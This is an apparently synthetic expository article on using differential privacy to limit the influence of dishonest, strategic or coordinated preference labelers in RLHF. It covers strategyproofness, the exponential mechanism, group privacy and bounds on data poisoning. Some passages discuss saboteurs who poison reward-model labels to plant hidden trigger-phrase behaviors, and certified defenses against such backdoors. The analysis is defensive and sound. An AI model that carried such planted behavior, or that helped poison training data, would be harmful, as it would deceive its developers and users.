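# Can differential privacy protect reward learning from dishonest or coordinated preference labelers?

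## How preference labels train a model, and what differential privacy promises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgments of which of two outputs is better. Developers use it when people can recognize a good output but nobody can define exactly what makes one good. The people who make these judgments, called labelers, include paid annotators and ordinary users of a product. The developer usually cannot check whether a label reflects what the labeler really thinks.

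Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can change the result of a computation. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 so that analysts could publish statistics without exposing the individuals behind them. The same limit may also help against dishonest labelers. If no labeler can change the trained system much, then perhaps no labeler can gain much by lying, or do much harm. How far this reasoning holds depends on what dishonest labelers want, how many of them act together, and what counts as one person's data.

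### From comparisons to a policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. Next, the developer shows labelers a prompt with two outputs, records which output each labeler picks, and uses the picks to train a reward model, which gives every output a score. Finally, the developer adjusts the policy, the system's rule for choosing outputs, to produce high-scoring outputs. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Within that process, RLHF mainly affects style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

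Professional labelers produce the comparisons used to train the most popular language models. Many applications also ask users to choose between two answers or rate one with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some developers train on this feedback. A labeler may mark how strongly they prefer one output, but developers commonly keep only which output was preferred. AI systems also supply some of the labels. The mix of human and AI labels in the latest models is not public, though Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

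The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(labeler picks A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring output has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged.

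To fit the reward model, the developer looks for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(picked) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. The slope of this expression determines how much a single label influences the scores, and its size is 1 minus the probability that the model currently gives to that pick. Suppose A's score is 2 higher than B's. Another label for A has an influence of 0.12, while a label for B has an influence of 0.88, about seven times as much. This is sensible if labelers are honest, because a surprising label carries more information, but it also gives a false label the most influence where it contradicts everybody else.

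The last step can magnify what the labels did to the scores. The developer maximizes the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the known solution, in which the probability of an output y to a prompt x is proportional to

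π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is the reference policy. With β at 0.1, a false gap of only 0.1 between two outputs multiplies the odds between them by e, or about 2.7. The same paper turns this formula around to get direct preference optimization: it writes the score in terms of the policy's own probabilities, so that the developer can fit the policy straight to the comparisons and skip the separate reward model.

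### Who might falsify labels, and why

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that labelers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. Inattention causes unintentional errors. People who falsify labels on purpose are harder to deal with, and they differ in their goals and in how much of the data they control.

The first case is a single labeler who wants the finished system to suit their own tastes or politics, such as an annotator who consistently marks down one side of a political dispute. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that this labeler has a private reward function and chooses labels to make the final policy score well on it. The developer chooses the prompts and outputs, and the labeler controls only their own picks.

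Such a labeler is in much the same position as a voter. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes preference training as an implicit voting rule, and voters often do better by exaggerating than by voting sincerely. Labelers can exaggerate under the Bradley–Terry model because it infers how strong a preference is from how often an output is chosen. A labeler who finds A slightly better than B would honestly pick A in perhaps 60 of 100 similar comparisons, but can report an enormous preference by picking A every time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) traces the incentive problem to this ability to misstate preference strength. In the limiting case it studies, where labelers can misstate which output they prefer but not how strongly, RLHF converges to a rule under which they gain nothing by lying.

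Economists call a rule with that property strategyproof. Write U for a labeler's utility, meaning how much they value the resulting policy. A training method is strategyproof if, for every labeler and whatever labels the others give,

expected U after honest labels ≥ expected U after any other labels.

It is approximately strategyproof if the inequality holds after subtracting a small stated amount, g, from the right-hand side, so that nobody can gain more than g by misreporting. An and Du call the largest possible gain "regret", so approximate strategyproofness means that regret is at most g. Definitions differ in which lies they allow. Kleine Buening and colleagues let a labeler answer as if they had a different reward function, but not flip particular labels afterwards, because they want to distinguish manipulation from correcting noise in the labeler's own answers. Pai and Roth (2018),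 in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, a survey of how differential privacy bears on economic rules, allow any report.

A strategyproof rule addresses only one person deviating while everyone else's reports stay fixed. It doesn't cover coalitions, which are sets of labelers who choose their reports together. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder acting alone does best by bidding honestly, but the top two can agree that the runner-up will bid nothing and then split the saving. Pai and Roth point out that strategyproof rules in general offer no protection against collusion. In labeling, a coalition might be a political group, a team of contractors with a shared interest, or one person behind many accounts, and the developer sees the same data in each case.

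A poisoner may want to make the system worse for everyone, or to plant a hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a chosen phrase. Depending on how they gained access, they may control prompts and outputs as well as labels. Theorists mostly ignore the motive and count the corrupted labels. The experiments in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) flip a fixed share of the labels, chosen at random. *SquareχPO* (2025) is more general, and treats a label as corrupted whenever it is not drawn from an honest labeler's probabilities.

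An incentive guarantee is the right protection against the lone partisan, who will label honestly if lying gains nothing. It doesn't help against a saboteur, because under a strategyproof rule a labeler who truly prefers bad outputs does best by saying so, and the developer then trains on that preference. Against a saboteur, the developer needs robustness, a guarantee that the reward model or policy stays accurate when someone has altered a stated share of the data, whatever their motive. Protecting against coalitions requires an incentive guarantee that holds for groups as well as individuals, and also robustness once a coalition supplies a large share of the labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues also distinguish strategic labelers from adversarial corruption, and observe that researchers have used mechanism design for the first and robust learning for the second. Differential privacy is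 interesting partly because it might provide both kinds of guarantee.

### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of a randomized procedure M, which here takes in the labels and puts out a reward model. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbors if one becomes the other when a single unit of data is replaced. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbors and every set S of possible results,

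Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The procedure has to be random. A deterministic procedure whose output depends on the data would give different results for some pair of neighboring datasets, and the inequality would fail for that pair when δ is 0.

The parameter ε sets the size of the permitted change. At ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so replacing one unit can raise or lower the probability of any result by roughly a tenth of its value. At ε = 3 the factor is about 20, and at ε = 8 it is almost 3,000. The parameter δ allows for exceptions and must be very small. A developer with 1,000 labelers could pick one at random and train only on that person's labels. This would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, but each labeler would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of determining the whole reward model.

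Pai and Roth restate the definition, for δ = 0, in a form closer to economics. For every way of assigning non-negative values to results, the expected value under D is at most e^ε times the expected value under D′. If D contains a labeler's false labels and D′ the same labeler's honest ones, this limits how much the labeler can expect to gain by lying. They bound that gain at 2ε for utilities between 0 and 1 and ε up to 1. The values can be anyone's, so the bound applies to a saboteur as much as to a partisan.

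The guarantee depends on the unit it protects. Neighboring datasets differ in one comparison under item-level protection, and in everything one labeler contributed under user-level protection. Someone trying to manipulate a policy will falsify all their labels, so user-level protection is the relevant kind here.

A definition of differential privacy must also specify which parts of a record may change. In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) protect only the labels, reasoning that the prompts come from public collections. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) also protect the prompt and both outputs, because a user's prompt may describe an illness, for example. Protecting only the labels is enough for a hired annotator who only picks between outputs.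 It gives no guarantee for a user who also writes the prompts, because the label-only definition compares only datasets with the same prompts.

### The running example: sensitivity and noise

Suppose 1,000 labelers give 100 comparisons each, 100,000 in all, and the training procedure has a user-level ε of 0.1 and δ = 0. These numbers will serve as the example from here on. Suppose also that the procedure has a 20% chance of producing a reward model that favors a certain political party when one particular labeler answers honestly. However that labeler changes their 100 labels, the chance stays between 18.1% and 22.1%.

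To get such a guarantee, developers normally add random noise in proportion to the sensitivity of the quantity they compute, which is the most that replacing one unit can change it. For a single number, adding noise from the Laplace distribution (two exponential curves back to back) with a scale of sensitivity divided by ε gives ε-differential privacy.

In the simplest case, all 100,000 comparisons concern the same two outputs, A and B, and the developer wants the share of labels that favor A. One labeler can change the count by at most 100, so the sensitivity of the share is 100/100,000, or 0.1 of a percentage point. Dividing that by an ε of 0.1 gives noise with a scale of 1 percentage point. If the true share is 60%, the published share will typically be off by about a point, and by more than 3 points only 5% of the time. If one labeler whose honest labels would favor A 60 times out of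 100 picks A every time instead, the share moves by 0.04 of a point, a twenty-fifth of the noise scale. Item-level protection at the same ε would need only a hundredth of the noise, but its guarantee would be correspondingly weaker for a labeler who falsifies everything.

Noise does more damage when the same labels are spread across 1,000 different pairs, with 100 labels per pair and each labeler judging 100 of the pairs once. One labeler can now shift 100 separate tallies by one vote each. The total sensitivity is still 100 votes, so a developer who publishes every tally must add noise with a scale of 1,000 votes to counts that run from 0 to 100, which makes the tallies useless. Private reward learning is practical only if comparisons on different prompts inform one shared model, so that the developer never has to rely on a small set of labels alone.

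Scores cause another difficulty because their sensitivity can be unbounded, and then no finite amount of noise is enough. With a single pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry gap is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of labels for A. If all labels but one favor A, switching the last one to A makes the gap infinite. A developer therefore has to limit the scores, or each labeler's influence on them during training, before adding noise. This limit provides part of the protection because it stops one labeler from having an extreme effect.

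### What carries over to the policy, and to groups

A labeler who wants to steer the system cares about the policy, not the reward model, so the guarantee has to survive the last training step. It does, by a property called post-processing. Let f be any further computation that turns a reward model into a policy without using the data again. For a set S of policies, let T be the set of reward models that f turns into members of S. Then

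Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ.

If f is random, the same argument works for each outcome of its randomness. The size of β does not matter, because a small β can turn a slight change in scores into a large change in behavior, but it cannot make that change in scores more likely.

Cho and Sun build their method on this property. They add noise only while fitting the reward model, then use the private scores to re-rank answers from the reference policy without weakening the privacy guarantee. Earlier methods added noise at every stage, where it can accumulate. Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model to protect, so the developer must add the noise while fitting the policy, and Cho and Sun warn that the result can be worse than the reference policy. The condition on f matters when the developer draws prompts for the last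 step from the labelers' own records. A guarantee that covers whole records then no longer carries over automatically, although a label-only guarantee does.

The definition speaks of one unit, but it extends to several. This is group privacy, and the proof takes two lines. Let D₀ and D_k differ in k units, and change the units one at a time, so that each of D₀, D₁, …, D_k is a neighbor of the next. With δ = 0, applying the definition k times gives

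Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S].

If δ is positive, the δ term also grows, to at most k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ for k labelers. In the running example, the factor for ten labelers acting together is e¹, or about 2.7, instead of 1.105. The outcome that had a 20% chance could now reach 54%, and with a large enough coalition the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the outcome's probability.

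Group privacy also converts between item-level and user-level protection. A developer who has item-level protection at ε = 0.1, with 100 comparisons per labeler, has user-level protection at only ε = 10, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000. Getting user-level protection at ε = 0.1 this way would require ε = 0.001 for each comparison. Randomized response flips each label with a known probability, and is a form of local differential privacy when applied before the developer sees the label. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, at ε = 0.001 it would keep each label as given with probability 0.50025. The labels would be almost random, so any workable method has to treat a labeler's contribution as a whole.

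Even then, an ε of 0.1 is much stricter than researchers have managed with language models. Zhang and colleagues ran a summarization test with 1,800 users and 50 comparisons each, or 90,000 in all, close to the size of the running example. They set ε at 3 and at 8, with δ at 0.00001, and protected only the labels. At ε = 3, every private method they tried won fewer than half of its matchups against the model before preference training, with GPT-4 as the judge. At ε = 8, their own method won 63% with the smaller of their two models. The running example therefore shows what the theorems would give under strong protection, but nobody has yet trained a good reward model at that setting with this much data.

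## Proofs that limited influence weakens the incentive to lie

An old idea in economics is that people who can barely affect a result might as well be honest. *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) first connected this idea to differential privacy. Its argument holds whatever results people prefer, so a developer who relies on it doesn't need to know what a dishonest labeler wants.

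### How much one lie can gain

Let u be the value a labeler places on the finished policy, scaled so that the worst possible policy is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. Let D contain the labeler's honest labels and D′ the false ones, with everybody else's labels the same in both. Differential privacy with δ = 0 gives

E[u(M(D′))] ≤ e^ε · E[u(M(D))].

Subtracting the honest value from both sides leaves

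gain from lying ≤ (e^ε − 1) · E[u(M(D))] ≤ e^ε − 1 ≤ 2ε.

The middle step holds because u is at most 1, and the last step because ε is at most 1. This is how Pai and Roth reach their bound of 2ε.

At ε = 0.1 the bound of 2ε is 0.2, but e^ε − 1 is only 0.105, so the last step nearly doubles the figure for the sake of a simpler formula. A more careful argument halves 0.105 again. Suppose a lie raises the chance of some set of results from a to b. Privacy requires b ≤ e^ε · a. The chance of all the other results falls from 1 − a to 1 − b, so privacy also requires 1 − a ≤ e^ε · (1 − b). The largest gap that satisfies both conditions is

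b − a = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2).

At ε = 0.1, this means going from 47.5% to 52.5%. The expected value of u can therefore change by at most 0.05, because u lies between 0 and 1. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) gives the same limit and extends it to positive δ, which raises the limit by at most δ.

In the running example, one labeler can therefore gain at most a twentieth of the difference between the worst policy and the best. The first bound can be tighter when the honest outcome is poor for the labeler. For the partisan whose favored outcome has a 20% chance under honest labels, that bound is 0.021.

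The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. The limit is 0.91 at ε = 3 and above 0.999 at ε = 8. Zhang and colleagues trained their language models at these two settings, so for those models the theorem rules out almost nothing. The limit is a worst case, and the real gain from a lie may be far smaller, but the proof doesn't establish this.

### Choosing among policies with the exponential mechanism

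McSherry and Talwar also introduced a general method for making a private choice, called the exponential mechanism. Suppose a developer has four candidate policies and asks each of 1,000 labelers to approve or disapprove of each one. Policy A gets 600 approvals, B gets 550, C gets 500 and D gets 300. Always choosing the policy with the most approvals would not be private, since a single approval can decide a close race. The exponential mechanism instead picks policy y at random, with probability proportional to

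e^(ε · q(y) / (2Δ)),

where q(y) is the policy's score and Δ is the sensitivity of the scores. Here Δ is 1, because one labeler can change each policy's count by at most one. At ε = 0.1 the mechanism picks A with probability 91.8%, B with 7.5% and C with 0.6%. D has a chance of about one in 3.6 million.

The formula includes a 2 because a labeler affects each probability in two ways. Changing one person's approvals can change a policy's weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). It can also change the sum of all the weights, which the developer divides by to get probabilities, by at most the same factor. Each probability can therefore change by a factor of at most e^ε.

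The mechanism's accuracy follows from a short calculation. A policy that trails the best one by t points has at most e^(−εt/(2Δ)) times the best policy's weight. If there are N candidates, the chance of picking any policy that far behind is therefore at most N · e^(−εt/(2Δ)). Setting this equal to a small number β and solving for t gives the accuracy theorem: with probability at least 1 − β,

score of the chosen policy ≥ best score − (2Δ/ε) · ln(N/β).

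With four candidates, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the chosen policy is within 88 approvals of the best at least 95% of the time. With 4,000 candidates, the margin grows only to 226. The margin does not depend on the number of labelers, so 88 approvals is a serious loss with 1,000 labelers but trivial with 100,000.

A labeler can still gain slightly by lying. Suppose a labeler approves of both A and B, valuing B at 1, A at 0.6 and the others at 0. Honest approvals give this labeler an expected value of 0.6264, and withholding approval from A raises it to 0.6277. The gain is about 0.0012, a fortieth of the theoretical limit.

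Training a reward model with added noise is a different procedure, so its accuracy needs a separate analysis. The limit on what a labeler can gain by lying applies to both procedures because it depends only on ε.

### What differential privacy adds to strategyproofness

An exactly strategyproof rule reduces the gain from lying to zero rather than 0.05, but such rules are scarce without payments. If people may have any preferences over three or more outcomes, the only strategyproof rules that can produce every outcome let a single person decide. Differential privacy needs no payments and works for any preferences.

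Relaxing exact strategyproofness can also improve the result. Pai and Roth compare two ways of pricing a piece of software for n buyers. An exactly strategyproof auction comes within order √n of the best single-price revenue, while the exponential mechanism comes within order (log n)/ε.

Another advantage is that the guarantee survives composition, meaning the use of the same data in several procedures. If two procedures are each ε-differentially private, anything the developer computes from both results is 2ε-differentially private. Strategyproof rules can stop being strategyproof when they are combined. For example, a majority vote between two options is strategyproof, but a developer might hold one vote between A and B and then a second between the winner and C. A labeler who ranks B first, A second and C last may then do better by voting for A in the first round, if A would beat C and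 B would not.

Developers reuse labels, for instance to train one reward model and then its successor. The guarantee still holds but weakens with each use. A developer who trains on the same labels once a month, at ε = 0.1 each time, has a total ε of 1.2 after a year, and the limit on one labeler's gain from the combined results rises from 0.05 to 0.54.

### Every report becomes nearly optimal

The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so a labeler can lose at most 0.05 by lying. If honest labels are nearly optimal, then so are false labels and random clicks, which means differential privacy removes most of the incentive to tell the truth along with most of the incentive to lie. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010) made this their main objection to McSherry and Talwar in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*.

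They also showed that lying can be everybody's best strategy. In their example, a seller must charge either 0.5 or 1 for software and chooses using the exponential mechanism, which favors the price that would earn more according to the buyers' reports. Suppose all the buyers value the software at slightly more than 1. A buyer who claims to value it at just over 0.5 makes the low price a little more likely and can still buy at either price, so understating is best whatever the others do. With 1,000 honest buyers and ε = 0.1, the first person to lie gains less than a trillionth. But if everybody lies, the price almost certainly falls to 0.5 and the seller loses half the revenue.

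Limiting what each labeler can gain by lying does not limit the total damage when many labelers have the same reason to lie, even if they never coordinate. This is a serious problem for preference labels, because a few hundred labelers who share a political view could each exaggerate slightly for a tiny benefit and together change the learned policy substantially.

Xiao (2012), in *Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?*, found that people can benefit from exaggerating in a simpler setting too. People stand at points on a line from 0 to 1, and each wants a facility built as close as possible. The exponential mechanism is more likely to choose locations with a smaller total distance to the reported positions. Suppose one person is at 0 and another at 2/3. If the second person claims to be at 1, every location has the same total distance, so the mechanism chooses uniformly, and the facility's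 average distance from 2/3 is 5/18, or about 0.278. The average distance is larger if the second person tells the truth, because locations just beyond 2/3 become less likely. Xiao proved that the lie helps at every ε, although an exactly strategyproof rule exists for this problem. The advantage is small, about 0.0006 at ε = 0.1.

*Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness* (Leung and Lui, 2012) gives two reasons to think people would not bother to lie for so small a gain: working out a profitable lie takes effort while telling the truth is simple, and lying is psychologically uncomfortable. The first reason fits auctions better than labeling. *Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2011) describes the objection of Nissim and colleagues as applying when profitable lies are easy to find, and a partisan labeler can easily find one by always choosing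 the answer that favors their side. Honest labeling can require reading two long answers carefully, which takes longer than clicking at random.

The scale from 0 to 1 also doesn't show how much a gain is worth to the labeler. If a campaign group would pay $1 million to have the best policy instead of the worst, a gain of 0.05 is worth $50,000 to it, far more than the cost of labeling 100 comparisons dishonestly. A hired annotator, however, may not care about the policy at all. Such an annotator gains nothing from either lying or honesty, and so will choose whichever is quicker, even if it saves only a few minutes. Differential privacy cannot fix that, so the developer has to rely on pay, quality checks or the annotator's conscience.

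### Punishing lies at random

Nissim and colleagues proposed a fix that makes honesty strictly better than lying. The organizer uses the private rule with probability 1 − q, and otherwise picks an outcome at random, regardless of the reports, and makes each person act as if their report were true.

They illustrate this with a government that can fund two of three retraining programs. Usually the government uses the private rule to choose the two. Occasionally it chooses a pair at random instead and assigns each person to whichever of the two they ranked higher. In that case, a false ranking cannot affect which pair is chosen, but it can put the person who gave it in the program they like less.

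Honesty is at least as good as lying when

(1 − q) · (gain under the private rule) ≤ q · (cost under the punishing rule).

If a lie gains at most 0.05 and loses 0.5, q must be at least 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. The paper's theorem uses the looser bound of 2ε for the gain and drops the factor 1 − q, which would raise the minimum q to 0.4.

A loss of 0.5 from lying is optimistic, because a random outcome exposes only some lies. If a lie makes a difference under just one of four equally likely outcomes, and the loss there is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.125. The developer would then have to ignore the labels with a probability q of about 0.29. Reducing ε to 0.02 lowers q to 0.07, but widens the accuracy margin in the four-policy example from 88 approvals to 438, out of 1,000 labelers.

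The accuracy bounds get much worse when there are many possible reports. Nissim and Xiao work through a case with 100 possible prices in *Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy*, where the smallest lie has an expected cost of only 0.00005 under the punishing rule. If the seller uses that rule a tenth of the time, ε must be below 0.0000025. By their accuracy bound, the private rule could then fall short of the best possible revenue by about 6 million full-price sales. The method works in principle for a large enough market, but few labeling projects have millions of participants.

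Punishment without privacy doesn't work either. Nissim and colleagues describe a seller who charges 1 if even one buyer reports a high value, and otherwise charges 1/n, where n is the number of buyers. If everyone else claims a low value, a buyer who truthfully reports a high one raises the price to 1 and loses almost the whole benefit. A small chance of punishment can't outweigh that loss. A modest penalty can exceed the gain from lying only if the private rule first makes that gain small.

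The main obstacle for preference labels is finding a penalty for lying. Nissim and colleagues require that any two kinds of people would make different choices after at least one outcome, and that the organizer can impose those choices. A developer has some of this power over users, because they will keep using the product, but almost none over a hired annotator who never uses the model or an activist who cares about what the model tells other people.

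Leung and Lui instead suggest checking a few people's reports of facts such as income, age or address. A developer can include comparisons with an agreed right answer, which would catch careless labelers, but has no record to check a labeler's taste against.

### Making reports binding

Pai and Roth describe a simpler repair that needs no lottery. A private rule still chooses the outcome, but each person's own treatment depends directly on their report. In the software auction, anyone whose reported value is at least the chosen price must buy at that price. Overstating therefore risks having to buy at too high a price, and understating risks missing a worthwhile purchase. Honesty is still only approximately optimal, because a lie can shift the price slightly in the liar's favor, but some false reports are now noticeably worse for the person than true ones.

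The closest equivalent in RLHF would be to give each user an assistant tuned to that user's own labels, alongside the shared policy trained on everybody's. Someone who falsely marked down every cautious answer would get a reckless assistant. Honesty would be the best choice if users lost more from a badly tuned assistant than they could gain by lying to influence the shared policy, which is at most 0.05 in the running example.

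Binding reports would work only for people who value their own assistant. A hired annotator has no use for one, and an activist could open a second account to label dishonestly while doing their real work on the first. So binding reports are more promising for ordinary users' feedback than for paid annotation, and they are least effective against the people with the strongest reasons to lie.

Both repairs weaken privacy. If the government assigns someone to a retraining program, anyone who sees the assignment learns something about that person's ranking. Xiao raises this problem with the punishing rule, as do Leung and Lui. *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* (2011) deals with it by assuming that cryptography hides what each person receives.

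A tuned assistant would also reveal its user's labels to anyone who could query it. But the shared policy would keep its privacy guarantee, and that may be enough to weaken the incentive to lie. Pai and Roth discuss a related method in which each person receives a separate recommendation, and only the recommendations to everyone else are differentially private in that person's report. This still limits what a liar can gain by influencing others.

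Xiao found a way to combine differential privacy with exact strategyproofness and no penalties. The organizer counts how many people gave each possible report, adds a random non-negative number to each count, and applies an already strategyproof rule to the noisy counts. The noise has the same effect as adding fictitious participants, and the rule remains strategyproof because it is strategyproof whatever the other participants report. The resulting mechanism satisfies differential privacy with a small positive δ.

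However, the error grows with the number of possible reports, so this method suits a vote on a handful of policies. A labeler who answers 100 two-way comparisons has 2^100 possible reports, more than 10^30, and the noise would overwhelm the counts. The method also requires the developer to start with a strategyproof rule. *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012) avoids the limit on the number of reports, but it requires payments.

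### Labelers who want to keep their answers private

This section has so far assumed that labelers care only about the policy, but some may also care about what their labels reveal. A person's choices between answers about religion, abortion or an illness could expose something they would rather hide. Differential privacy weakens this reason to lie, but it also reduces the benefit of honesty, and the harm from the remaining privacy loss can exceed that reduced benefit.

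In Xiao's example, based on the facility problem, an agency uses the noisy counts to choose a location and then publishes them for other agencies to use. If nearly everyone lives at one end of the line, the chance that one person's report changes the location shrinks exponentially as the population grows, but the information the published counts reveal about that person stays roughly proportional to ε. In a large enough population, anyone who places even a modest value on privacy does better by reporting the popular end wherever they live. People therefore lie even though the procedure is differentially private and, if one ignores the value of privacy, exactly strategyproof.

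Chen, Chong and colleagues (2012), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, showed that publishing less can solve the problem. Applied to labeling, their simplest case is a vote between two policies. The developer adds random noise to the margin of victory and announces only the winner. Now consider one labeler and any particular value of the noise. If this labeler's vote does not change the winner, the announcement is the same either way, and so is whatever it reveals. If the vote does change the winner, then voting honestly makes the preferred policy win. Honesty is therefore best as long as

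value of getting the preferred policy ≥ 2F,

where F is the most that any announcement could cost the labeler in privacy. Chen and colleagues assume that F approaches zero as ε does, because an announcement that was almost equally likely whatever the labeler reported reveals almost nothing. The condition doesn't depend on the number of voters, so it holds even in a lopsided vote where each person has a negligible chance of deciding the result.

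The noise reduces accuracy only slightly. Switching one vote changes the margin by two, so ε-differential privacy in the sense used here requires noise with a scale of 2/ε, twice what Chen and colleagues specify. With this noise, the winner trails the most popular policy by less than 2/ε votes on average. At ε = 0.1, that is less than 20 votes, however many people take part.

A reward model reveals much more than the winner of a vote. Xiao also proved that a published summary must reveal a substantial amount about somebody if it accurately gives the share of people who have each property in a rich enough set. A reward model is close to such a summary, because under the Bradley–Terry model it predicts, for any pair of outputs, what share of labelers would prefer one to the other. A developer who wants honest answers on sensitive topics therefore has a reason to keep the reward model secret,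 though this would help only partly because outsiders can still query the policy.

These results also assume that people care enough about the outcome. *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals* (2014) accepts that people who value privacy very highly may lie. It aims for rules that give everyone else reason to tell the truth and that are accurate if few people value privacy that highly. It also warns against counting on the loss of privacy to deter anyone, since differential privacy gives only an upper limit on that loss and the real loss may be zero. A hired annotator who does not care which policy wins fails the condition of Chen and colleagues if losing privacy bothers them at all, and may choose the answers that reveal the least.

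## Proofs linking privacy to robustness against corrupted data

Weakening the incentive to lie doesn't stop a saboteur, so the developer also needs to limit the damage false labels can do. Differential privacy provides such a limit because its definition compares datasets regardless of why they differ.

### How many changes an attacker needs

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, assume a very well-informed attacker. This attacker knows the whole dataset and the training procedure, including how the procedure generates its noise, and can alter, add or delete up to k items. The only thing the attacker can't know is which noise the procedure will draw. The attacker assigns a cost to every possible model, such as its distance from the model they want, and tries to make the expected cost small. If costs are never negative and δ = 0, then

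expected cost after k changes ≥ e^(−kε) · expected cost before.

The proof uses the fact that the expected value of a non-negative cost is the area under the curve of P(cost > a) plotted against a. One change to the data can shrink each probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so it can shrink the area by at most the same factor. Repeating this argument for k changes gives the theorem.

Dividing the cost by τ therefore takes at least ln(τ)/ε changes. At ε = 0.1, halving the cost takes at least 7 changes and cutting it tenfold takes at least 24. In the running example, the minimum for halving the cost is 7 of the 1,000 labelers, but under item-level protection at the same ε it would be only 7 comparisons.

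These figures are minimums, so the theorem doesn't show that 7 labelers are enough. The attacks that Ma and colleagues tried did less damage than the theorem allows.

The minimum also depends on how one describes the attacker's goal. Suppose honest labels give a 10% chance of a policy with some harmful behavior, and the attacker wants to raise that to 50%. If the cost is 1 when the behavior is absent and 0 when it is present, the expected cost has to fall from 0.9 to 0.5, and the theorem rules this out only for fewer than 6 changes. Ma and colleagues also prove a version for gains, which they treat as negative costs. In that version, k changes can multiply an expected gain by at most e^(kε). Going from 10% to 50% is a fivefold increase, which takes at least 17 changes. Both bounds hold, so the attacker needs at least 17 labelers.

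*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines all the (ε, δ) bounds that a procedure with noise satisfies. Together they form a curve, called the privacy profile, that gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. Earlier certificates against poisoning used one point of the curve or a coarser summary, so their guarantees were weaker than they could have been. The new method certifies how many changes to the data cannot alter the prediction that most training runs would produce. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, if 90% of runs agree on a yes-or-no prediction, the method certifies 16 changes. However, estimating the level of agreement requires many training runs, which would be expensive for a large reward model, and the paper's experiments use small image datasets.

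### What a positive δ gives away

With δ = 0, an attacker cannot reduce a positive expected cost to exactly zero. With a positive δ they might, because each change can divide a probability by e^ε and also subtract a little from it. If the cost starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and δ is 0.00001, the theorem no longer rules out a cost of zero after 86 changes. This makes little practical difference, because even with δ = 0 the guaranteed cost after 86 changes is only 0.00009. The minimums of 7 and 24 stay the same.

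Rare outcomes are another matter. Suppose a hidden behavior has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing under honest labels. If δ = 0, then 50 dishonest labelers can raise that chance to at most 0.015%. With δ at 0.00001, the limit is

e^(kε) · p + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1),

where p is the original chance, and this comes to 1.4%. Nearly all of it is due to δ. A developer who worries about planted behaviors, which honest labels would almost never produce, therefore needs a much smaller δ than one who worries about a general drift in the policy.

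### When a private answer stays accurate

Developers usually care less about an attacker's expected cost than about whether the trained model is still accurate. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, give the standard theorem on this, which they describe as folklore. Take a private method that estimates some true quantity from n people's data, with δ = 0. Suppose its error is at most α, except with probability β. Then for any γ between 0 and 1, the method tolerates a corrupted share of

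τ = ln(1/γ)/(nε),

in the sense that its error is still at most α, except with probability β/γ.

The proof uses the set of all answers that are off by more than α. On honest data, the method outputs an answer in that set with probability at most β. Corrupting a share τ of the data means changing τn people's data, and by group privacy this multiplies the probability by at most e^(ετn), which equals 1/γ.

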